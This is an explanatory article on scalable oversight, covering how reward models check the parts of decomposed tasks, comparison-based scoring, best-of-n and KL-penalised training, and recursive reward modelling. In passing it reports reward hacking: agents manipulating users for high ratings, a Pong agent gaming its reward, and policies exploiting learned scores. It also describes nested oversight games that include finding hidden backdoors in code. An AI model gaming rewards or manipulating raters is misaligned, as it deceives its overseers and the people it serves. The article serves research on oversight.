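# Reward models as checkers of the parts of a decomposed task

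## Why long tasks are split up and how the parts can be checked

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a score, how people would judge an output such as a summary or a piece of code. Developers use the scores to train a second model to produce higher-scoring outputs. When a task is too long or too difficult for anyone to judge the whole output, developers can split the task into parts, ask people to judge outputs for the parts, and train the reward model on those judgements. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published similar proposals in 2018, and OpenAI tried the method on summaries of whole novels in 2021.

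Training depends on a signal of which outputs are better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal could come from. For some tasks a program can supply it, for example by checking who won a game of Go. For others people can supply it, by labelling images or judging whether a simulated car drives well. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough to judge an attempt at them. The signal could in principle come from observed outcomes, but new data on the health of transit systems would arrive with a ten-year delay.

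The time a long task takes is a separate obstacle from its difficulty. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that hired readers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it. That is over 50 times as long as one of the short summarising tasks into which the researchers split each book. In the time people spent on 100,000 judgements and summaries of short parts, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

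Work can be hard to check because it is difficult to judge, not only because it is long. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists outcomes that a user would struggle to evaluate directly, including machine code, a folded protein, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Splitting a task almost always reduces how much a checker has to read at once, but it reduces the difficulty only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which can't be assumed.

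Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding something easier to measure, such as how often the words of a summary relate to its topic, but training would then optimize the model for that measure. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for the satisfaction users report may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### Splitting a task into a tree

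Wu and colleagues illustrate decomposition with a research report on climate change. The report is too much to judge at once, so a person splits it, and splits the pieces again:

- Write a research report on climate change interventions.
  - List the most promising interventions.
    - How effective is reducing food waste?
    - How can nations coordinate when each gains by leaving the effort to others?

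The two questions at the bottom are leaf subtasks, which people answer directly from the original material without splitting them further. The list of interventions is a composition subtask because it uses the answers to the subtasks below it, and writing the report is the final composition. A split is useful only if each subtask is simpler than the task above it and the answers help a person to judge or do that task.

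Two operations are enough to work through such a tree. "Decompose" asks for the answer to a simpler task, and "Respond" answers the current task using any answers that have already come back. Wu and colleagues write the procedure as a few lines of recursive code. The code takes a task and a list of subtasks with their answers, which starts empty. If it decomposes, it names one subtask, runs the whole procedure on it, adds the answer to the list, and starts again on the original task with the longer list. If it responds, it writes the answer and stops.

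For the climate report, the procedure would first create the subtask of listing interventions. To build that list, it would create a subtask about food waste and, once that was answered, another about coordination, then combine the two answers. It would return to the report only after the list was finished, and could then create another subtask or start writing. Because "decompose" produces one subtask at a time, a later subtask can depend on an earlier answer.

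Developers can write a program to split a task or respond to its parts, or they can train a model to do either. For books, a program cuts the text into chunks, so only the responding needs a trained model. The model summarises passages in leaf subtasks and consecutive summaries in composition subtasks. There is no such rule for splitting up a climate report. A person or a model has to decide which questions are worth asking, and any question left out at that stage never reaches a checker.

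Combining the answers also takes judgement. In the transit example of Christiano and colleagues, a person comparing two designs asks which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. To combine the answers, the person has to decide, for instance, how much a cost today weighs against a cost in twenty years. According to the paper, the split only has to help at all, even if it is inefficient, because the model can learn from any answer slightly better than the one it gives unaided.

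*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) tests the approach on five algorithmic puzzles. One puzzle gives a permutation σ, which sends each of up to 64 items to an item in the same set, and asks where item x ends up after σ is applied many times. Because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), a question about 2k applications can be split into two questions about k. A hand-written program, standing in for a person, supplied the splits. Depending on the puzzle, training took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If people were supplying the examples, this difference would determine whether the training was affordable. But the puzzles were designed to split cleanly, and the paper acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity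 for AI Safety* (2026) still lists that question as unresolved, and notes that subtasks can be under-specified or lose context.

### Subtasks and steps

A chain of reasoning also divides a long piece of work into short ones, but each step depends on the steps before it. In solving 3x + 5 = 20, for example, one step gives 3x = 15 and the next gives x = 5. A checker cannot judge the second step without seeing the first. In the climate tree, by contrast, a checker can judge the answer about food waste without seeing the answer about coordination.

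A subtask has its own input and output. A step is the extreme case, a subtask whose input includes all earlier steps. Later steps in a chain therefore take more reading to check, and a verdict that a step follows from the earlier ones doesn't show that it is true. If the first line had wrongly read 3x = 18, then x = 6 would follow correctly from it and still be false.

Real decompositions often fall in between. Later passages of a novel make little sense alone, so Wu and colleagues gave the model each new passage along with as many of its earlier summaries as would fit. A leaf subtask late in the book therefore depended on the outputs of earlier leaves, and a mistake in one leaf could spread to later leaves as well as to the summaries above it.

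### People, programs and learned models as checkers

The model that produces the outputs is called the policy. A policy maps everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. One policy can handle every subtask in the tree. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for leaf and composition subtasks, but a single model did better.

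Something must then check what the policy produces. People are the obvious choice, but there can be too much output for them to check all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Such training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having people reward all of it directly would be too expensive. The researchers instead trained a reward model on people's judgements and used it to score the rest, so they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

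A program can check an output when success has a clear test, such as whether code runs or a sum matches a known answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks crisp and tasks without clear criteria fuzzy. Programs can also check subtasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on practice tasks written by a model, uses verifiable rewards for the subtasks within them. An analysis of which interactions contributed to the final task found that the share was larger with subtask rewards than without, even though a reward for declaring subtasks could encourage irrelevant ones.

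Many subtasks in a report on climate policy would be fuzzy, so the cheap way to check them is with a learned model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that cheaper AI judges can cover far more inputs than expensive oversight, but are less accurate and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine-made labels as potentially brittle or exploitable.

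A high score from a learned checker means that the model predicts a favourable human judgement. Either the prediction or the judgement may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about errors in the judgement, because human judgement errs systematically on some fuzzy tasks, and a reward model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the error. A score is therefore only an estimate that the output is good, which is a weak form of verification. A program can provide stronger verification, though a passed test proves only what the test covers.

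### Why people compare outputs and seldom grade them

Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs for the same input. Turning these choices into a score requires a statistical model of how people choose. Grades may seem better at first, because two grades can be turned into a ranking, while a single comparison gives only one bit of information.

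Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments with 100 online workers each. In tasks such as estimating people's ages or the distance between cities, some workers gave numbers and others picked the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into rankings and counted mistakes, or disagreements where no correct answer existed. Direct comparison had the lower rate and took less time in all seven experiments, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. For city distances, the error rate was 17% with comparison and 46% with scoring. The advantage was slight for advertising taglines, at 29% against 31%.

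*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) offers the plausible explanation that grading requires an evaluator to hold one standard throughout, while comparing does not. Graders' standards can differ widely. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average grade was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, out of a maximum of 5, and the annotators agreed more when they compared items instead of grading them. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found the same for computer-generated gestures, with a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

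Side-by-side comparison has drawbacks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when language models are the judges, it magnifies unimportant differences of tone or style and can produce circular preferences. Comparing outputs and rating them singly may not measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of outputs shown in pairs were inconsistent with ratings of outputs shown singly in 58% of 500 comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on grades was about as accurate as those trained on comparisons, so the main advantage of comparisons may be that people make them faster and more consistently.

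A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is correct, which matters for decomposed tasks. If two answers about food waste are both wrong, a person will still prefer one of them, and the record will show a winner. Someone who judges a step right or wrong at least has to consider whether it is correct.

### Three meanings of "scale"

Researchers file all this under scalable oversight, and the word "scale" covers several different demands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets two definitions next to each other. Amodei and colleagues, in 2016, meant the effective use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. For decomposed tasks it helps to separate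 three demands:

- **More subtasks.** An average book in the OpenAI experiment gave about 200 leaf subtasks and about 20 compositions directly above them. Each is short, but each is also a place for a mistake.
- **Subtasks harder than a person can judge unaided.** Here a single subtask is enough to cause trouble. Bowman and colleagues report some encouragement: people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant on exam and reading questions did substantially better than the assistant alone or than they had done unaided.
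- **More training against the score.** The policy searches ever harder for outputs that the reward model favours. When the 2017 Atari experiments stopped collecting new judgements early, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score any, and played endless volleys.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. A method might handle thousands of easy leaf subtasks but fail on one that experts dispute, and Bowkis and colleagues expect such disputes to remain after a task is decomposed. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so there is little practical experience to draw on so far.

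Researchers who accept that long tasks need splitting still disagree about how to check the parts. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. A second approach labels each reasoning step right or wrong and trains a process reward model to score steps. A third rewards only work that passes a check involving no learned model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against step scoring for agents in production, because the evidence for step scoring comes mainly from mathematics and code. Researchers also disagree about whether a learned score stays accurate once a policy is trained against it, how errors and labelling costs grow with the number of subtasks, and whether doing each part well is enough to do the whole task well.

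## How comparisons become a score that a model can be trained on

One leaf subtask from the climate report is "How effective is reducing food waste?" A language model writes two answers, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices on many questions, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The modern form of this procedure goes back to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons.

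A composition subtask needs an extra stage to produce its input. Wu and colleagues ran their best available model on the lower subtasks, joined the resulting summaries, and then sampled two outputs for a person to compare. They treated each subtask as a separate training episode and passed no reward between subtasks, so the reward for a leaf summary didn't depend on whether it helped with the summary above it.

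### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number, the score r(x, y), where x is the input to the subtask and y is the output. Nearly all developers connect people's choices to these scores using a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out the derivation. Each output has a positive strength p, and the chance that a person prefers output a to output b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). An output with three times the strength of its rival should win three times out of four. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score allows scores to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of a then gives:

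P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, unrelated to the permutation puzzle above. The chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of a loss over all the recorded choices:

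loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

As the gap grows, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(gap). This rate is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 at a gap of 1.0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3.0. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide gap therefore have little effect on training, and pairs that it ranks wrongly have the most.

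If 73% of people choose answer a over answer b, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is 1.0. The gap thus reflects how consistently people choose one answer, not how much better it is. If two answers about food waste differ only in a spelling mistake, almost everyone will choose the one without it, so the gap should be large. If one answer instead contains a serious error that most readers miss, the gap will be small or the answer with the error will score higher.

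The formula also penalizes human mistakes heavily. If the scores differ by 10 and a person clicks the wrong answer, that record has a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The predicted chance then stays between 5% and 95%, so no single record can have a loss above about 3.0. One number per output also can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

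### Why the score has no pass mark

Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the score of every output for the input x. The gap between any two of those outputs becomes:

(r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted choice or the loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 fit the data as well as 102 and 101, or −3 and −4. Christiano and colleagues noted that their data left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". They had only one constant to set, because they had people compare video clips that began in different situations, which put the rewards for all those situations on one scale. When people only compare answers to the same question, a different constant can be added to the scores for each question without changing the fit.

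In practice one network scores all the inputs, so similar questions will probably get scores in a similar range. But the comparisons don't require this, so developers can't rely on it.

The free constant hardly matters for training, which only has to favour better outputs over worse ones for the same input, but it greatly limits how developers can use the scores for verification. They can rank several answers about food waste, but no particular score means "acceptable". They also can't compare scores between subtasks. If the food-waste answer scores 4.0 and the answer about coordination between nations scores 1.0, the second may still be the better piece of work. A developer with time to have people check only ten answers out of 200 therefore can't simply choose the ten with the lowest scores. Averaging the scores wouldn't measure the quality of the whole report either.

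### Anchoring the score

To set a pass mark, developers have to tie the scores to something outside the comparisons, such as work done by people. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A positive score then roughly means that a summary is better than a typical reference summary. But a single shift for the whole dataset doesn't remove the separate constant in each post's scores.

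Subtracting the score of a human answer h to the same input removes the free constant. Applying σ to the difference, r(x, y) − r(x, h), gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the model's answer y. A developer could then accept any answer with a predicted chance of at least 50%. But this requires a human answer for every subtask, and a developer who had all of those would have little use for the model. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) takes a related approach in training, scoring each output by comparing it with a known correct answer, and reports that the model exploited the reward less as a result.

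Human-written summaries can also be a poor standard. Labellers gave only 23% of the Reddit reference summaries full marks for overall quality. On a set of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred an article's opening sentences to its reference summary.

Absolute ratings are another possible anchor. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict people's ratings of an answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. A cut-off on that scale has the same wording for every subtask, though raters may apply it differently. They then trained this model further on comparisons, which made it more accurate. But the second stage can shift the overall level of the scores, so developers would have to recheck a cut-off afterwards.

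The same project also collected a more direct anchor. People comparing two answers could mark both as invalid when they were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers left these judgements out of the training data because they identify no winner. They would be among the most useful records for verification, since they show the lower limit of what is acceptable.

The third option is to calibrate the scores on a sample of outputs that people have labelled acceptable or not. Developers look for the score above which, say, 95% are acceptable. Since the constant can differ between kinds of subtask, each kind needs its own labelled sample. Developers can also train on such labels from the start. The outcome reward models that Lambert describes learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and output a probability of correctness, which has the same intended meaning for every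 input. Training on right-or-wrong labels for single reasoning steps has the same advantage.

Calibration works only if some cut-off separates good outputs from bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right answers. The model with the highest overall result got 81 out of 100 on this part, and others near the top got as little as 67. If a reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one, no cut-off can accept all the right answers and reject all the wrong ones, even for that single question.

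### Three ways to optimise the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which requires no further training. The policy writes n outputs for a subtask, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so the free constant doesn't affect the choice. The extra writing and scoring must be repeated every time the method is used. For a book with about 220 subtasks, best-of-16 means writing and scoring about 3,500 summaries.

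Selecting outputs by score changes their distribution, and researchers usually measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n the usual figure is ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the share of the policy's possible outputs that score below a given output. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n samples, the probability density of u is n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, which gives the formula. With n = 16:

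ln 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats

Even 1,000 samples give a divergence of only 5.9 nats. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a deliberately weak penalty to train one policy that reached a divergence of 250.

The formula is exact only if no two samples are ever the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, such as "yes" and "no". If the reward model prefers "yes", best-of-16 returns "no" only when all 16 samples are "no", a 1 in 65,536 chance. The true divergence is then about 0.69 nats and can't exceed ln 2 for any n, while the formula grows without limit.

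They also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely output. For a paragraph-long summary with δ of one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers but misleading for subtasks that ask for a word or a number.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become likelier. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which makes the objective:

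maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, normally the same model before reinforcement learning began. E is the average over inputs and over the policy's outputs, and β sets the price of moving away. For a single output, the reward becomes:

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the penalty for an answer that has become 20 times more likely is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model learned from. The second reason is important because a policy that moves too far can keep raising its score while the real quality of its outputs falls.

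The objective has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If two answers differ in score by 1.0, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better one by e², or about 7. A β of 0.05 multiplies them by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The penalty alone would then hardly restrain a fully trained policy, and much of the restraint comes from stopping training early. The free constant in the scores doesn't change this solution, because adding a constant to every score for x multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

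A third method is to retrain the policy on its best samples. The policy generates n outputs for each of many inputs, the reward model scores them, and developers train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring output for each input. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta used best-of-n outputs this way to train Llama 2, and later researchers have developed more refined ways to train a policy to reproduce the best-of-n distribution. The extra samples are needed only during training, and afterwards the policy generates one output per subtask.

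Keeping the best sample for each input requires no anchor. But if all n answers to a hard question are wrong, the policy learns to imitate a wrong answer. Developers could avoid this by keeping only samples above a fixed score, but they would need a pass mark, which comparisons don't supply.

None of these methods is clearly best. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is also the easiest to undo, because it leaves the policy unchanged. But its gains diminish quickly. The chance that the highest-scoring of n samples outscores one fresh sample is at most n/(n + 1), which is already 94% at n = 16.

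### Information and noise in comparisons and ratings

A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, and a comparison can carry up to one. Noise reduces both figures. In the Reddit experiment, pairs of researchers agreed on the better summary 73% of the time. If the researchers erred independently and equally often, each picked the better summary about 84% of the time, and each choice carried only about 0.36 bits.

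Wang and colleagues test most directly whether comparisons are worth this loss, because their annotators both rated and compared the same answers. The strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, so the two kinds of judgement largely matched. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons therefore capture differences that are too small for a five-point scale to record.

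Comparisons weren't obviously less noisy than ratings. Annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Their raw choices scored 0.49 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers dropped outlying judgements, widely disputed tasks and pairs with no clear winner, the figure rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. Removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure doesn't show that people found comparing easier. The filtering also meant that the reward model never trained on the most closely matched pairs.

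The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of data. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0% on the original RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, slightly above the 91.5% for the model trained on plain comparisons. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the comparison model to 92.7%. Starting from the rating model and then training on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. These are small differences on one benchmark, but they suggest that developers who need a pass mark could also collect ratings without losing accuracy.

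Comparisons can train a better reward model than scores do, even when the scores contain no human error. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiments in which a program supplied exact scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned to predict the scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

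The same experiments are relevant to how large a subtask should be. On the robot tasks, a comparison of two longer clips was more useful for training the reward model than a comparison of two short ones, but less useful per frame of video. People needed some time to get oriented in even a very short clip, and beyond that, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer made up most of the total. Readers of text presumably also need time to get oriented in each piece, so splitting a task into very small pieces could waste much of their time.

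### Whether accuracy on a test set predicts usefulness in training

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that people, or an answer key, mark as better. Pairwise accuracy takes little compute to measure, but it poorly predicts how well the score will work for some uses.

Even for best-of-n, accuracy on pairs can mislead, because the reward model has to pick one winner from many candidates. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs and on lists in which one good answer had to outrank all the others. On requests that could lead to harm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, were almost equal on pairs, at 76.4% and 75.9%. On lists, Claude scored 51.8% and Skywork scored 60.3%. The researchers found that the list test tracked later best-of-n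 results more closely.

Malik and colleagues used a similar design, in which most questions had one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, high enough to be useful for choosing a model. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where the benchmark helped only to rule out the weakest. Models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models gave poor results when they were built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. A developer who downloads the top model from a leaderboard could therefore end up with a worse policy.

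*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 rank four answers exactly as 2.49, 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52 do, but the second set gives the algorithm almost no training signal. The paper proves that the time needed to improve the policy grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a large number wouldn't solve the problem in general, because a reward model can spread its scores widely over outputs that the policy almost never writes and still give nearly equal scores to the outputs it does write.

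In their main experiment, the researchers built a reward model with perfect accuracy but very little variance. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on outputs from other models had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the comparison included the artificial model and few others, and "true quality" was the score of another reward model. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on, because inaccurate reward models eventually stopped producing real gains. For best-of-n, the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always best, which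 fits the much higher correlation that Malik and colleagues found there.

Results from 2026 mostly suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it will be in training. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the policies trained with them was between 0.22 and 0.38. On one of these benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. But a second measure, which also considered whether the reasons were sound, had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on the same benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' tastes, reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning on its own test, and no more than 0.14 on two older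 tests.

*RoboReward* (2026) found a strong relationship between accuracy and training results on simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy as the average distance between the predicted reward and the true one. Unlike pairwise accuracy, this measure takes into account the level and spread of the scores, but it requires known true rewards, which nobody has for a fuzzy subtask such as the food-waste question. The practical substitute is to have people compare fresh outputs from the policy being trained, separately for each kind of subtask, and to check how widely the reward model spreads its scores over those outputs.

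## The case for repeating reward modelling up a hierarchy of subtasks

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose outputs people can't judge without help, such as long climate reports and novels. Their case for it depends on two assumptions.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that a reward model can learn what users want "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues argue that most people learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning models have already learned other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They concede that learned models often fail on unfamiliar inputs, but don't think this contradicts the assumption.

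The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, many more people can recognise a gripping novel than can write one. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they couldn't do themselves. They also don't need to know which of an agent's actions led to a good result, because the reinforcement learning algorithm determines that. People who teach by demonstration, by contrast, must already know how to do the task well.

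Leike and colleagues mention an exception, which is that checking a bare "yes" or "no" can take as much work as answering the question. They suggest asking for an explanation too, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. This is convincing for mathematical proofs but less so for forecasts, because an explanation of why a carbon tax will cut emissions can be coherent and still wrong.

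### Agents that help to judge other agents

Developers first train agent 1 on a task that people can judge unaided. Agent 1 then helps people judge agent 2's outputs during its training, and at each later step agent k − 1 helps people judge agent k. A helper might look up information, summarise a large amount of material, or answer a question that the person has split off from the overall judgement.

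Suppose agent k writes fantasy novels. Judges would need many hours to read each one. A helper could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the judges would use these reports to decide which novel is better. Leike and colleagues point out that each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and that most educated people could do them. But a plot summary of a whole novel is also hard to check, so the people judging the summary might need another helper with the even simpler task of summarising single chapters.

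The scheme therefore splits the judging into subtasks, which are questions about a finished output. In the climate example, the subtasks were pieces of the report.

Leike and colleagues require a helper's task to be simpler than the task it helps people to judge, and in a narrower domain. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give an example where this could fail. Judging a plan to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. The helper tasks then return to the subject of climate change without becoming any easier.

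The other condition is that the evaluation covers every aspect of the outcome, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of aspects to check and another could point out what the list omits. People would then only have to recognise an omission, though the second agent would still have to find it.

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested on algorithmic puzzles. In iterated amplification, copies of the current model answer the parts of a question, a person combines their answers, and the next model learns to imitate the result. In recursive reward modelling, a person and helper models instead judge the next model's answers. If judging answers is easier than writing them, the next model can find answers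 that the person and helpers would recognise as good but could not have written.

### The argument by induction

Mathematicians can prove that a statement holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar argument for trusting the whole hierarchy:

1. People can judge agent 1's task unaided, so reward modelling produces an agent that does what they intend.
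2. If agent k − 1 does what people intend, its help lets them judge agent k accurately, so reward modelling makes agent k do what they intend too.

If both statements are true, the last agent can be far more capable than any person and still do what people want. People only have to make judgements they can manage with the help available. At each successive level, they do a smaller share of the judging and leave more of the detail to agents they have reason to trust.

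The argument works only if the second statement preserves the same property at every level. A statement about a number is either true or false, but an agent trained on a learned score will only roughly do what people intend. If a slightly unreliable helper leads to a slightly less reliable agent, which helps to train the next one, the property weakens at each level and the induction fails. For the induction to hold, errors must stay within a fixed limit however many levels there are. Leike and colleagues call this an open question. They suggest that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might correct errors before they spread. They also stress that their proposal is not guaranteed to succeed.

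*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises 2025 experiments by Engels and colleagues on nested oversight, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones in a chain. The experiments used four games, including debate and finding hidden backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. This suggests that the steps between levels should be small, but it doesn't show whether errors build up over many small steps.

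### The analogy with problems that are easy to check

Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science that Irving and colleagues introduced earlier in 2018. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

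One NP problem is to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. With 20 towns, checking a proposed trip means looking up 20 roads, while finding one by trial and error could mean trying about 60 million billion trips. Faster methods exist, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

In logical notation, such a problem asks whether ∃x. φ(x), meaning "there is an x that passes the test φ". In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes an output x and a person applies the test. Adding a helper gives a formula with two alternating quantifiers:

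∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

This means "there is an x such that, for every y, the test is passed". Saunders and colleagues interpret y as a critique, so the formula asks for an answer to which nobody can make a valid objection. A person then only has to judge whether a given objection is valid. Each further level adds another quantifier, such as a critique of the critique, and corresponds to a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly difficult problems. Saunders and colleagues place training methods in the hierarchy as follows:

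| What people do | What the model learns to produce | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | Imitations of the demonstrations | 0 |
| Judge outputs unaided | Outputs in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Judge critiques, and judge outputs with a critic's help | Outputs in which people find no flaws even with that help | 2 |

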